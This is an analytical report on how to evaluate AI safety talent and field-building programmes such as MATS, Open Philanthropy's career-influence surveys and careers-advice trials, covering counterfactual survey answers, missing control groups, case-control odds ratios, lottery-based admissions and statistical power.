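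Vague wording makes this worse, as the "possibly" and "probably" in the MATS survey show. Suppose that 100 alumni have each published a paper, and 78 of them give one of those two answers when asked whether the programme made the difference. Suppose "possibly" means a 20% chance that the paper would not have existed without the programme, and "probably" means a 75% chance. If 60 people answer "possibly" and 18 answer "probably", the expected number of papers that exist because of the programme is 60 × 0.2 + 18 × 0.75, or about 26. If the two counts are swapped, it is about 49. The survey would report 78% in both cases, although the second implies nearly twice the impact.

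"Possibly" is also easy to agree with, because almost anything that happens to someone a year after a ten-week research programme possibly would not have happened without it. Organisers could ask for a percentage instead, or at least report the "probably" answers first.

Even if a paper definitely would not have existed without the programme, the programme may not have increased the total number of papers by one, because the author might have spent those months writing a different paper or doing a useful job. MATS asked whether a version of the same publication would have happened, which is a different question from whether the person would have contributed as much in some other way.

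Some of the answers contradict each other. One alumnus organised two conferences on singular learning theory, a mathematical approach to understanding neural networks. They reported that the conferences probably would not have happened without MATS, but also that MATS had sped them up both by less than six months and by more than six months. Perhaps they were thinking of the two conferences separately, but MATS can't have sped up a conference that would never have happened without it.

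The accounts from founders are more persuasive. One respondent wrote that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, would not exist without MATS. Another said that the research agenda behind Timaeus, a research group, would probably have emerged anyway, but more than a year later. These respondents may be wrong, but their claims are about particular events that an evaluator could investigate. The evaluator could ask where the founders met, who suggested the idea and who first funded it, and check the answers with others who were there. If MATS is the reason that one successful organisation exists, this could easily matter more than the average of 72 questionnaires.

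MATS also found that 30% of alumni would have taken part without a stipend, which was $4,800 a month at the time. The auditor considered this possibly the most important result in the survey, because people keen enough to do a research fellowship unpaid are the most likely to enter the field on their own. This reasoning has some merit, but people will also work unpaid to get something they can't find elsewhere, such as an experienced mentor. The result is good evidence that the stipend made no difference to whether these alumni attended, but little evidence of what they would have done if MATS had not existed. It would help to know what else they had applied for at the time.

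A newer MATS survey, from the third quarter of 2025, asked how the programme had helped. The analysis covers 106 of the 123 respondents, those from the fourth cohort onwards. Thirty-two respondents credited MATS with increasing their research or technical skills, 30 with strengthening their CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. Thirteen mentioned one-to-one support from staff.

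Skills were the most common answer, although MATS's commentary on these numbers says that connections and a stronger CV "dominate the list" and that alumni named skills less often. The commentary makes more sense if it refers to groups of answers, since the CV, connections and references total 75 mentions. But respondents could evidently choose more than one answer, so that total may count the same person three times. The data do not show whether MATS mainly trains people or mainly vouches for them, which was also the point of dispute over ARENA.

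MATS's text puts the share of respondents working at an AI safety organisation at 50% to 80% or more in each cohort, but its table puts it at 83% to 100%. The table also places between 50% and 100% of each cohort at a frontier lab, a company building the most advanced AI systems, which implies a share of about 81% across all respondents. In one group of 18, the table places everyone at a frontier lab and 94% at an AI safety organisation as well. The analysis probably misclassified some employers, and neither column is reliable enough to quote until MATS has checked it.

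The publication rates are more believable, but they are hard to compare between cohorts. In the two groups from the eighth cohort, 40% and 33% had published something since MATS, compared with 64% to 100% in earlier groups. The eighth programme took place in summer 2025, so its fellows had barely finished, if at all, when MATS sent the survey. Their lower rates are therefore not evidence that fellows were getting worse. To compare cohorts fairly, MATS would have to survey each one at the same interval after the programme, for example at 18 months.

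MATS treats the 2025 survey as an upper bound on its impact because successful alumni are more likely to respond. This is a sensible reading of the employment figures, but not of all the results. For example, the analysis counted blank answers about funding as no funding, which lowers the funding rate.

Organisers of another fellowship have tried to turn this kind of judgement into a score. In their example, they rate a fellow's expected career contribution at 2 before the programme and 10 afterwards. They then ask her, and themselves, how much of the change the programme caused, and settle on 10%. That gives 0.8 points of impact, whereas 20% would have given 1.6. Recording the first score in advance is an improvement because nobody can adjust it later, but the result still depends on a percentage that neither the fellow nor the staff can reliably know.

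With little extra work, a programme could check how far to trust these answers by asking every applicant, before it announces its decisions, what they expect to be doing in 18 months if they are turned down. Most will be turned down, and the organisers can compare their predictions with what they go on to do. If half of the rejected applicants who expected to be working in AI safety are doing so 18 months later, the programme has some basis for correcting its fellows' estimates of what they would have done without it. Applicants would need to know that their answers had no effect on selection, or they would write whatever they thought would get them in.

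### Getting people into the field sooner

In response to the audit, a MATS staff member said that the programme's main goal is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, not to admit only people who would otherwise have stayed out of the field. MATS deliberately picks the strongest applicants, and he argued that they would go elsewhere if they had a better option.

This is a reasonable aim, but a programme that achieved it could look useless in a survey that asked only whether alumni would have entered the field eventually. Suppose that 60 of 100 fellows are in the field after one year, 75 after two, and 80 from the third year on. Without the fellowship, the numbers would have been 35, 60 and 80. The fellowship has added nobody in the long run, but it has added 25 people for one year and 15 for another, or about 40 years of work.

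The value of those 40 years depends on how much time is left to do the work. If careers last for decades, 40 years of work is roughly one extra researcher. The same staff member thinks there are probably only a few years left before AI systems match human abilities in general. If the period that matters is four years, 40 years of work equals ten extra researchers working throughout it.

However, a different goal still needs a counterfactual. Saying that a fellow entered the field a year early requires knowing when they would have entered otherwise. The argument that fellows would go elsewhere if they had a better option suggests that they expected MATS to be good for them, but it does not establish the counterfactual, because they might have been nearly as well off with their next choice.

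The 2024 survey offers only limited support for the idea that MATS mainly speeds up work that would have happened anyway. Far more alumni said that a publication might not have existed without MATS (78%) than said that it had appeared at least a month sooner because of MATS (24%). The reverse would be expected if acceleration were the main effect. The effect on careers may be different, but the report has no figures on how much sooner alumni got a job.

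To test the claim, MATS would need to know when each fellow started their first full-time job in AI safety, and when similar people who did not take part, such as narrowly rejected applicants, started theirs. Many of these dates are on public profiles. The time to a first job should be measured from the day of the admission decision, because measuring from the end of the fellowship would leave out the time spent in it. Someone who does ten weeks at MATS and then a six-month extension could spend most of a year there, while a rejected applicant might already have a job.

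The analysis also has to include people who never get a safety job. If five fellows out of 100 were hired within a month and the other 95 left the field, the average time to a job among those hired would be under a month, even though most fellows never got one. A better measure is the share of fellows working in the field, compared with the share of the comparison group, at six months, one year, two years and later. If the fellows start ahead but the comparison group catches up, the programme speeds up entry into the field. A gap that remains after three to five years means the programme has probably brought in people who would otherwise have stayed out.

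## Surveys of people who already work in the field

An alumni survey records where one programme's participants went. A funder can instead pick people who already do valuable work and ask what led them to it, as Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) did in 2020 and 2023.

Asking people who already work in the field what led them there is efficient when few of the people a programme reaches ever enter it. If one in 200 students who try a reading group ends up in AI safety, an evaluator would have to follow 10,000 students to find 50 who do. Surveying 50 people already in the field takes only 50 questionnaires. Respondents can also name anything that influenced them, such as a blog or a friend, whereas a programme's own survey mostly covers the programme.

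These surveys only sample people who are already in the field or close to it. This makes it hard to distinguish an influence that changed people's careers from one that almost everybody with their interests came across.

### Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey

Eli Rose and Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy designed the 2020 survey to help decide which community-building projects to fund. It covered people doing, or interested in, longtermist work, which aims to improve the distant future, mainly by preventing global catastrophes. Many worked on AI, but others worked on biosecurity or community building, so the results do not describe AI safety alone.

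Advisers in each of these areas recommended people whose careers they expected to do a lot of good, and whose prospects they thought had improved since mid-2017. To show how high the standard was, Rose and Zabel asked the advisers to imagine that the person was about to be magically barred from the field, and to consider whether they would give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to prevent it.

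Open Philanthropy invited 242 people, and 217 replied. It paid them $200 each, which they could keep or give to charity, and told them that the questionnaire would take two hours, though Rose guesses that three was more typical. The response rate of 90% is almost double that of the MATS alumni survey, so non-response could distort the results only a little. If 60% of the 217 gave some answer, the true figure for all 242 must be between 54% and 64%. However, a high response rate does not correct for the omission of people whom no adviser thought of.

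The people they did think of were unusual. *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021) reports that 61% had studied at one of the world's 15 top-ranked universities, and 39% had a doctorate or were working on one. They were also much more involved in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, than the respondents to a larger survey of that movement.

Advisers then gave each respondent a weight, their best guess at the expected value of that person's career. A respondent with a weight of 200 counted as much as two with a weight of 100. One adviser scored all 217 people using their CVs, career plans and colleagues' comments. Others changed the scores they disagreed with, and Open Philanthropy averaged the results. Most weights were below 100 and a few were far higher. Open Philanthropy has kept the weights secret because few people want to read a funder's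 estimate of their career's value.

Weighting makes sense in principle, because helping someone matters more if they go on to do exceptional work, but it can be circular. OpenAI scored much better with the weights than without them, because its employees tended to have high weights and to credit their employer. An adviser who believed that jobs at OpenAI were valuable would have given its staff higher weights, and their praise of OpenAI would then have counted for more, whether or not the jobs were valuable.

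Rose repeated the analysis without roughly the bottom 30% of respondents by weight, and the main results barely changed. This suggests that people the advisers hardly knew were not driving the results, but the advisers could still have misjudged the people they knew well.

### Four measures of influence

The questionnaire began with open questions. Respondents listed anything since the age of 11 that had raised their expected positive impact above that of people with similar abilities and backgrounds, such as siblings or classmates. They then chose the four most important items. The first measure of an influence was its share of these 867 choices. About 38% of the choices were either specific people or organisations, writings and discussion groups that Open Philanthropy was tracking. The rest varied widely and included a generally altruistic mindset and "my mom".

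The second measure was the percentage of respondents who mentioned an influence anywhere in their open answers. It captures more of the moderate effects, but a passing mention counts as much as a description of a life-changing influence.

Respondents next saw a list of 34 organisations, writings and meeting places, and rated how much each had helped or hindered them. The third measure, impact points, converts these ratings into numbers. "Slightly helped" is worth 1 point, "helped" 3 and "helped a lot" 10, and the three grades of hindrance are worth −1, −3 and −10. Someone who ticked both "slightly hindered" and "helped" contributed the average, (−1 + 3)/2 = 1. If v is the number of points a respondent gives an influence and w is that respondent's weight, then

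influence's share = (sum of w × v for that influence) / (sum of w × v for all influences)

Finally, respondents named the three influences from the list that had helped them most. The fourth measure was each influence's share of those choices.

The point values can decide which programme comes out ahead. Suppose 10 people said a workshop "helped a lot", at 10 points each, and 40 said a newsletter "helped", at 3 points each. If all respondents had equal weight, the newsletter would score 120 and the workshop 100. If "helped a lot" were worth 15 points instead, the workshop would score 150 and come out ahead, and nobody knows which value is closer to the truth.

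Showing respondents a list, rather than asking open questions, made an even bigger difference. Local and student groups came first or tied for first with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours on both open-question measures, but came fourth and seventh on the two list measures. Open Philanthropy came first or second on the list measures and 13th or 15th on the open-question ones. Rose suggests mostly ignoring its high ranking, because respondents knew the survey came from Open Philanthropy and may have been thanking it for funding other items on the list.

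Rose also looked closely at 50 respondents and found that about a fifth contradicted themselves, naming one organisation, piece of writing or group among their top four factors and then preferring a different one when they saw the list. Rose suspects that when people are asked whether an organisation helped them, they sometimes answer the easier question of whether they like it, though a list can also remind them of something they had forgotten.

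Rose recommends giving the four measures roughly equal weight. The open questions probably deserve more weight for finding out which programmes changed careers, because someone whose life a programme changed should be able to name it without a reminder. The list is better for collecting small effects, but people are least able to judge those.

Before the survey, Rose and Zabel thought it plausible that a few projects had more than 100 times the impact of the others. The highest-scoring of the 34 influences received about 40 times as many points as the lowest, and none received more than 10% of the total, so they moved towards the view that impact is spread more evenly. The scoring method may partly explain this result. One person can give at most ten times as many points for the greatest help as for the slightest, but if a workshop leads someone to start a research organisation and a podcast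 only improves someone's mood, the real ratio could be in the thousands. The other measures compress such differences further, since every mention counts equally apart from the weights.

### The 2023 survey and the case for field-building

Open Philanthropy's second survey again asked people to name, without prompting, the four most important influences on their careers. The respondents included staff at AI companies and safety organisations, as well as people early in their careers. Sixty per cent named at least one programme or organisation that the capacity-building team was funding. University groups were the individual influence named most often.

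| Influence | Respondents who named it (of 329) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences (EAG and EAGx) | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Redwood Research | 9 | 3% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |

Asya Bergal, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, uses these results in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) to support one premise of the naive case for field-building, that talented people can be persuaded to join the field. Drawing on the surveys and many conversations, she argues that easily run projects "reliably influence people's career trajectories in substantial ways", although one might expect careers to depend too much on accident for anyone to steer them deliberately. She concludes that many of the people now joining the larger safety organisations would do more good by founding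 field-building organisations or joining them early.

The survey is decent evidence that such projects have influenced some careers, but much weaker evidence that they do so reliably, because reliability depends on how many people went to the same groups and conferences and then did something else.

*AI safety fieldbuilding*, 80,000 Hours' guide for people considering this kind of work, cites the figure less carefully under the heading "Fieldbuilding works". It changes 60% to "over 60%" and leaves out Bergal's warnings about how she found the respondents. 80,000 Hours also has a stake in the result, because it receives money from Coefficient Giving and was credited by a fifth of the respondents.

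### The people who did not enter

Epidemiologists face a similar problem when they study a rare disease. In a case-control study, they ask patients what they were exposed to, then ask the same of similar healthy people. If 60% of lung cancer patients drink coffee, we can't tell whether coffee is linked to the disease without knowing how many other people drink it. Open Philanthropy's surveys cover people who already work in the field, who are the cases, but have no control group.

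In a hypothetical AI safety example, the cases are 100 people who entered the field, 60 of whom had contact with a field-building programme beforehand. The controls are 100 people who were equally able and interested a few years ago but went into other work. In each group, the odds of contact are the number of people who had contact with a programme divided by the number who did not.

| Group | Had met a programme | Had not | Odds |
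|---|---|---|---|
| Entrants | 60 | 40 | 1.5 |
| Non-entrants, if 60% had met one | 60 | 40 | 1.5 |
| Non-entrants, if 20% had met one | 20 | 80 | 0.25 |

The odds ratio is the entrants' odds of having met a programme divided by the non-entrants' odds. In each of the following cases, 60% of entrants had met a programme, so their odds are 1.5. If 60% of non-entrants had also met one, the ratio is 1.5/1.5 = 1, and meeting a programme has no association with entering the field. If only 20% of non-entrants had, the ratio is 1.5/0.25 = 6. If 80% had, the ratio is 1.5/4, or about 0.4, which would suggest that the programmes put people off.

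When few people enter the field, an odds ratio of 6 means that those who had met a programme were about six times as likely to enter as those who had not. If the two groups really were alike in every other way, the share of entrants who are in the field because of the programmes would be

60% × (1 − 1/6) = 50%

With an odds ratio of 1, the same formula gives zero.

The real surveys provide slightly more information than this, because respondents identified which programmes were important, not just which ones they had encountered. But that information depends on their judgement, which has the same weaknesses here as in an alumni survey.

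Rose's data on universities show that the credit a student group receives is a poor guide to how many people would have entered the field without it. The groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received 40% to 55% of all the impact that respondents attributed to student groups, and Rose suggests that there may have been room for groups to do much more at places like MIT. But 7% of respondents had been undergraduates at MIT, compared with 8% each at Oxford and Cambridge, which each have nearly three times as many undergraduates. Per student, MIT supplied about twice as many people as either of them, with much less apparent help from a student group. This doesn't prove that student groups are useless, because MIT has many students who are interested in computers.

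Adding controls would be difficult but feasible. Open Philanthropy could have picked people at random from its respondents' university courses, kept those who remembered being worried about AI at the time, and asked both them and the respondents which events they had attended. Asking respondents to nominate friends would be easier, but friends tend to go to the same student groups, which would pull the odds ratio towards 1 even if those groups had a large effect. Attendance records would be better than memory, since people who made a career in AI safety have more reason to remember a talk about it.

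### Career histories

Bergal supplements the survey with the stories of people who she thinks are doing high-impact work. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, summarised most of the stories, and she quotes what each person considered most important. She acknowledges that she cherry-picked the stories to some extent.

In some of the stories, a career could easily have gone elsewhere. Neel Nanda, who now leads research at Google DeepMind, was expecting to go into finance when he spoke to 80,000 Hours in his second year at Cambridge. The adviser persuaded him to explore AI safety before he was certain about it and introduced him to researchers, some of whom he already knew but had not approached. In 2020 he nearly accepted a job at the trading firm Jane Street, but did three AI safety internships instead.

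A job offer is much better evidence of a counterfactual than an answer of "possibly" on a questionnaire, because an evaluator could ask to see it. It shows where Nanda might have gone, but not which influence kept him from going. He had also read about AI risk as a teenager, met people in the community at a summer camp, and made friends through his university's effective altruism group. COVID had put him off doing a master's degree.

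Asking only whether people would have entered the field without a programme can miss the programme's main effect, as Marius Hobbhahn's case shows. He read a book about superintelligence in his first week at university in 2015, took a machine learning PhD to prepare for safety work, and had a grant to do some before he joined MATS. He would almost certainly have entered the field without the fellowship, but it gave him time to develop an agenda and find colleagues for Apollo Research. A respondent to the MATS alumni survey said that Apollo would not exist without MATS.

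Others describe a smaller effect. Catherine Brewer, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, estimates that having friends at Oxford who thought about AI safety led her to take it seriously about six months earlier. In the survey's table, an influence like that would count as much as one that led somebody to found an organisation.

The histories are more useful for learning how programmes influence people than for learning how often they do. They repeatedly describe someone established in the field taking a personal interest in a newcomer. Students in Harvard's AI safety group kept encouraging Gabriel Wu, now at OpenAI, to apply for opportunities. Adam Kaufman, who went from the same group to Redwood Research, thinks a conversation in a hot tub with Redwood's chief executive at a retreat probably got him his job.

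Larger samples also suggest that personal contact matters. In the 2020 survey, specific people received about 30% of the credit that went to people, organisations, writings and groups combined. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, which had about ten times as many respondents, found that personal contacts were the only factor that had affected a majority of them, for better or worse. An organiser could reasonably respond by giving participants more time with experienced researchers and fewer talks. But Bergal did not collect histories from people who had similar conversations and then took jobs outside the field, so the histories can't show how often such conversations fail to bring people into it.

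### Memory, money and delay

Respondents in 2020 had first heard of effective altruism or related ideas about five years earlier, on average. People tend to turn their past into a tidy story, and Rose takes seriously the possibility that they exaggerate the role of particular events. They may also misremember what they were like. On average, respondents had heard of these ideas at 20 and thought 16 would have been the best age to hear of them, but some may have been imagining a 16-year-old who already agreed with them.

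The respondents were also answering a funder. The 2020 survey was not anonymous, and many respondents worked in areas that depended on Open Philanthropy's grants. Bergal warns that in the 2023 survey, the funder's name may have primed people to think of projects it supported. An independent researcher who kept respondents' names from the funder would reduce both problems at little cost.

The way Open Philanthropy found respondents is probably a bigger problem. Some of the advisers in 2020 worked at organisations on the list of 34, and advisers recommend people they know, often because their own organisation trained or employed them. Such an organisation would do well in the survey even if every respondent answered honestly. In 2023, some respondents came from field-building organisations. If 80 of the 329 did, and all 80 named a funded programme, the total would reach 60% even if only 47%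 of the others named one. Coefficient Giving could settle this by publishing the result separately for people it found in other ways.

Finally, this kind of survey describes past influences. Rose noticed that people took two to four years from first hearing of the ideas to becoming involved enough for an adviser to recommend them. Most of the influences in the 2020 survey date from 2015 to 2018, and most of those in the 2023 survey from 2020 to 2022. MATS only began in the winter of 2021–22, so its six mentions are weak evidence of how it compares with 80,000 Hours, which had been advising people for a decade.

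In the LessWrong discussion of *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, Bergal writes that the time between getting involved and doing useful work is now often less than a year. If so, a survey today could be more up to date, though people may do useful work before they are known for it. She also thinks that more people now come to AI safety directly, and fewer through effective altruism. If she is right, a funder that divided its 2026 budget by the 2023 percentages would favour a route that fewer newcomers now take.

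### Unplanned influences and harms

The open questions did not reveal a major influence on the field that funders had overlooked. The closest to a surprise in 2020 was the blog *Wait But Why*, which was not on the list of 34 and mattered to only a few people. The survey did suggest that the writings of Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and Peter Singer had each done more for respondents than some entire organisations, which a programme would not learn by surveying its own alumni.

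Open Philanthropy also tried to find out about harm. It told respondents that criticism based on gut feeling was welcome, and asked how they felt about each influence as well as whether it had helped. Negative ratings made up less than 10% of the impact points for all but a few influences. But for one influence, which Rose does not name, only 17% of non-neutral feelings were positive. Organisations and writings linked to the rationalist community, which grew up around LessWrong, drew more negative reactions than others on average, even when their overall effect was good.

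However, these complaints come from people who stayed. Rose describes the data as mainly success stories and expects to learn little from them about people who were put off entirely. 80,000 Hours thinks that people rarely give up on AI safety after one bad impression, but admits that those who don't get involved are hard to survey. Some could be found through student groups and conferences, which have lists of people who came once and never returned.

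The surveys would miss a more serious harm even if those people replied. In the LessWrong discussion, one reader argued that field-building has probably done much more harm than good so far if it is to blame for the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Bergal answered that it would then also deserve credit for the whole movement concerned with catastrophic risk, and that without it the world would be facing the same dangers with less preparation. A commenter from MATS added that its alumni in safety jobs outnumber those in jobs advancing AI capabilities by eight to one.

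This disagreement is about whether respondents' careers are good for the world, so respondents can't resolve it by reporting what influenced them. In 2020 the advisers judged that question in advance when they set the weights. They gave OpenAI's employees high weights, so any programme that had helped those employees gained points. Someone who thinks those employees' work is harmful would give them negative weights, and the same answers would then count against the programmes. Without access to the weights, nobody outside Coefficient Giving can work out how much the rankings would change.

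## Randomised trials and lotteries among applicants

A funder that surveys only people in the field has no comparison group. A programme with more good applicants than places can create one by drawing lots for the places. An evaluator then checks what the winners and losers are doing a year or two later.

A lottery removes the selection effect because the draw doesn't depend on any trait of the applicants, including traits nobody recorded, such as determination or having a friend at Redwood Research. Without the programme, winners and losers would therefore do equally well on average, apart from chance differences. Chance may still put a few more determined people among the winners, but statisticians can calculate the likely size of such errors, which shrinks as the groups grow.

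### What a programme can randomise

A fellowship with 120 places could fill only some of them by lottery. It could admit the 60 applicants it most wants, reject those it considers unsuitable, and draw lots for the other 60 places among 120 applicants near the threshold. The result would apply only to people near the threshold, since the strongest 60 might benefit more or less than they do. A result for this group is useful to a funder deciding whether to pay for more places.

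Applicants who lose the lottery will also apply elsewhere, and some will get into a similar fellowship or the next cohort of the same one. The trial therefore compares an offer of this fellowship now with whatever else applicants can find. If other fellowships take most of those who lose the lottery, the trial could show no effect even if fellowships as a whole make a large difference.

A course that can eventually take every applicant can use a waiting list. Its organisers randomly decide who starts in January and who starts in June, and compare the two groups in May. Nobody loses a place, but the comparison ends when the second group starts. Five months is long enough to measure what people have learned, but too short to see most career changes.

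Organisers who don't want to delay anyone can randomise encouragement instead. Suppose that a course has a mailing list of 10,000 people and sends a personal invitation to a random half of them. Of the 5,000 people who get one, 1,000 take the course, compared with 250 of the other 5,000. Two years later, 400 people in the invited half work in AI safety, compared with 325 in the other half. The invitations produced 750 extra participants and 75 extra people in the field, so

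effect on those who took the course because of the invitation = 75 / 750 = 10 percentage points

This assumes that an invitation affects careers only by getting people onto the course. The design also needs a lot of people, because most of those invited never enrol. Even with 10,000 people, this trial would have only about an 80% chance of distinguishing the effect from luck.

A programme can also choose its participants freely and randomise what they receive. *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (2025) randomly assigned more than 90 novice counsellors to practise on patients simulated by a language model, either with or without AI-generated feedback. The study had no group without AI training because the researchers mainly wanted to know which aspects of the training build skill. The design can show whether adding feedback to practice helps, but not whether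 practice alone is better than no practice.

AI safety organisers could use the same approach to find out why a programme works. The critic of ARENA thinks it mainly gives participants a credential. ARENA could randomly offer half of each cohort extra time with a teaching assistant, and everyone would still have ARENA on their CV. If the extra teaching raised scores in a practical test but had no effect on job offers, that would suggest that getting hired depends less on skills and more on the credential or contacts. With about 26 people in a cohort, ARENA would have to repeat this many times.

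Organisers can test two parts of a programme at once. With 120 fellows, they could toss one coin per fellow to assign extra mentor time and another to assign career coaching, which would make four groups of about 30. They could estimate the effect of extra mentor time by comparing the roughly 60 fellows who got it with the roughly 60 who did not, since coaching would be about equally common in both groups. They could estimate the effect of coaching in the same way, so both estimates would use the whole cohort. They could also check whether the two parts work better together, but much less precisely.

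It is often easier to assign something to a whole research stream, but fellows who share a mentor tend to do well or badly together. If a stream has m fellows and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes, the number of fellows is worth only

total fellows / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With five fellows in each stream and a correlation of 0.2, 120 fellows provide about as much information as 67 independent ones.

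### How many people a trial needs

The main problem with trials of AI safety programmes is that cohorts are small. Suppose that 60 applicants win a place and 60 do not, and that half of them would enter the field without the programme. If p is that share and n is the number of people in each arm (the winners are one arm and the losers the other), the standard error, or typical size of a difference due to luck, is

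√(2p(1 − p)/n) = √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5/60) ≈ 9.1 percentage points

Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if luck alone would produce one that large, in either direction, less than 5% of the time. This requires a difference of at least 1.96 standard errors, which is 18 points here.

Power is the probability that a trial will find a significant difference if the programme has an effect of a given size. If the true effect is exactly 18 points, about half of such trials will produce an estimate below 18, so the power is only 50%. To reach the conventional 80%, the true effect has to be 0.84 standard errors larger, which makes it about 26 points (2.8 × 9.1). The programme would therefore have to raise the share in the field from 50% to 76%.

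The same reasoning gives the number of people needed in each arm to detect an effect of size δ:

n = 2p(1 − p)(1.96 + 0.84)²/δ²

| People in each arm | Smallest effect detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|
| 60 | 26 points |
| 120 | 18 points |
| 200 | 14 points |
| 390 | 10 points |
| 1,570 | 5 points |

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. The hypothetical fellowship earlier in this report raised the share of its fellows in the field from 65% to 80%, which would be a very good result. A trial with 60 people in each arm would have slightly less than an even chance of detecting it. If the true effect were a rise from 50% to 60%, the chance would be about one in five.

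A small trial that finds no significant effect is therefore weak evidence that a programme fails. Suppose 33 of the 60 winners end up in the field and 30 of the 60 losers do. The difference is 5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −13 to +23. This is compatible with a programme that puts people off and with one that is extremely good. A significant result from a small trial is also misleading, because it tends to exaggerate the effect. If the true effect is 10 points, a trial of this size will reach significance only if the observed difference is at least about 18 points, so the published figure will be nearly double the true effect or more.

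A programme with more suitable applicants than places can detect smaller effects by following more of the people who lose the lottery. If a programme drew 60 winners from 300 suitable applicants and followed the other 240, the smallest detectable effect would fall from 26 percentage points to about 20, although the larger pool would include weaker applicants. Even an unlimited number of losers would only reduce it to 18.

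Trials of parts of a programme can measure outcomes closer to the teaching, such as marks for a research plan, where effects are likely to be larger. If scores on a first-day test correlate at 0.6 with scores on a last-day test, adjusting for the first-day scores cuts the number of participants needed by 36%.

Programmes can also combine cohorts. A fellowship that ran a lottery for 60 of its places three times a year would have more than 390 people in each arm after seven cohorts, or a little over two years. The estimate would average over seven slightly different versions of the fellowship.

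### Trials in comparable settings

Nobody appears to have published a trial that randomly assigned people to an AI safety course or fellowship. The closest in subject matter is a survey experiment in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), which randomly assigned AI experts one of four short readings and compared their reactions. Three were warnings about technology, by Stuart Russell, Bill Joy and Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, a magazine article about preventing malicious uses of AI, served as a baseline because it did not mention existential risk. Reactions to a short reading are poor evidence of how ten weeks of research affects a career.

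Two trials of careers advice are much closer in form. Animal Advocacy Careers' *Evidence from two studies of EA careers advice interventions* reports on a nine-week online course and a one-hour advising call, similar to those 80,000 Hours offers, for people who wanted to help animals. Staff preregistered both trials and randomly invited 161 of 321 applicants to the course and 68 of 134 to a call. The rest got an email apologising that the service was unavailable to them.

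Staff compared everyone they had invited to the course with everyone they had not, as far as they had data, whether or not the invitees took part. Only 42 of the 161 invitees completed the whole course. Comparing just those 42 with the control group would have reintroduced the selection effect, since people who finish an online course tend to be unusually keen.

Six months after applying, people invited to either service did better on most measures, such as changes in career plans, but not on attitudes. Animal Advocacy Careers called this tentative evidence of a positive effect. Rethink Priorities then reanalysed the data with other methods and found effects of similar size, but none were statistically significant.

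Many applicants never answered the second survey, and more dropped out of the control group than the invited group. The draw made the two groups similar at the start, but they were no longer comparable once different kinds of people stopped replying in each group. If rejected applicants who had lost interest ignored the survey, the remaining control group would look unusually committed and the trial would understate the effect. The trial would overstate the effect if people who disliked the course didn't reply.

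Staff also looked up applicants on LinkedIn 7.5 to 13 months after they applied, which avoids this problem. The results again looked promising, but judging whether a job is an improvement is subjective. A reader who had helped with the study recommended using a rater who does not know which group each person was in.

Animal Advocacy Careers guessed that the course was slightly more cost-effective than the calls. The trials provide little support for this, because applicants chose which service to apply for, and those who wanted a call already knew more about effective altruism. A fair comparison would randomly assign a single pool of applicants to the course or a call.

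The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning skills at four-day workshops, randomised some of its admissions in 2012. It surveyed both groups beforehand and about a year later, and found gains in emotional stability and in confidence about solving problems. Staff did not write up the trial at the time because they thought it too small to be informative, a decision CFAR's researcher later called a mistake. Small trials are most useful when others can combine their results, which requires writing them up.

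For its next study, CFAR surveyed 135 people before and after a workshop, with no control group. Keys explains in *2015 Longitudinal Study* that randomising again would have meant finding people who wanted to attend and keeping them away for a year. The larger sample made the estimates more precise, but CFAR could not tell how much people would have changed without the workshop.

Since 2013, New Zealand's Health Research Council has awarded its Explorer Grants by lottery among the applications that reviewers judge good enough. Barnett, Blakely and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, compared the winners and losers, 88 researchers in all, over an average of 3.8 years. A fellowship could run a similar lottery among applicants near its threshold.

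The winners published at 0.95 times the rate of the losers, with a 95% credible interval (the range that probably contains the true ratio) from 0.67 to 1.39. A grant could therefore have reduced a researcher's publications by a third or raised them by more than a third. For citations the ratio was 1.06, with an interval from 0.79 to 1.43. In an announcement by HERC, a health economics centre at Oxford, Philip Clarke, a co-author of the trial, described the results as inconclusive but considered the trial an important proof of concept. He and his colleagues are now working with the British Academy, which uses a lottery for its small research grants.

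### The dispute over randomising MATS

In the discussion of the 2026 audit of talent programmes, a commenter from global health suggested that MATS randomise admission among the best applicants for one cohort. A MATS staff member objected that mentors choose the fellows and, because mentors are volunteers, MATS can't make them supervise people they don't want. He thought weaker fellows would waste the time of top mentors, who are much harder to find than good fellows, when there may be only a few years before AI matches human abilities. He added that the most valuable results, such as new research organisations, take 6 to 18 months to appear.

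He also doubted that a trial would change much, though he thought it might help funders compare fellowships with academic grants, or persuade staff like him to do something more useful. The commenter replied that the detailed results could help improve the programme. For example, a trial might show that fellows get more jobs but not better ones, or that fewer of them end up advancing AI capabilities.

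MATS could avoid most of the problem with mentors by letting them choose who enters the draw. Each mentor could name two applicants they would be equally happy to supervise, and staff would toss a coin to choose between them. A mentor with a clear favourite would take that person without a draw. Each research stream used to review its own applications, but MATS began reviewing them centrally in summer 2026. Its staff could therefore run the draw and make sure that another mentor did not admit the applicant who lost.

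MATS has almost as many mentors as fellows, so many mentors would be choosing at random between two applicants for their only place. If half of them were willing, each cohort would add 50 people to each arm. Eight cohorts, or just under three years, would be enough to detect an effect of 10 percentage points.

Critics argue that applicants near the threshold are hard to rank anyway, and BlueDot Impact's experience gives this some support. Its *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* reports that 14% of the applicants it had rated "strong yes" submitted a high-quality project, compared with 12% of the others. If a mentor's two candidates are that close, the mentor loses almost nothing when one is chosen at random.

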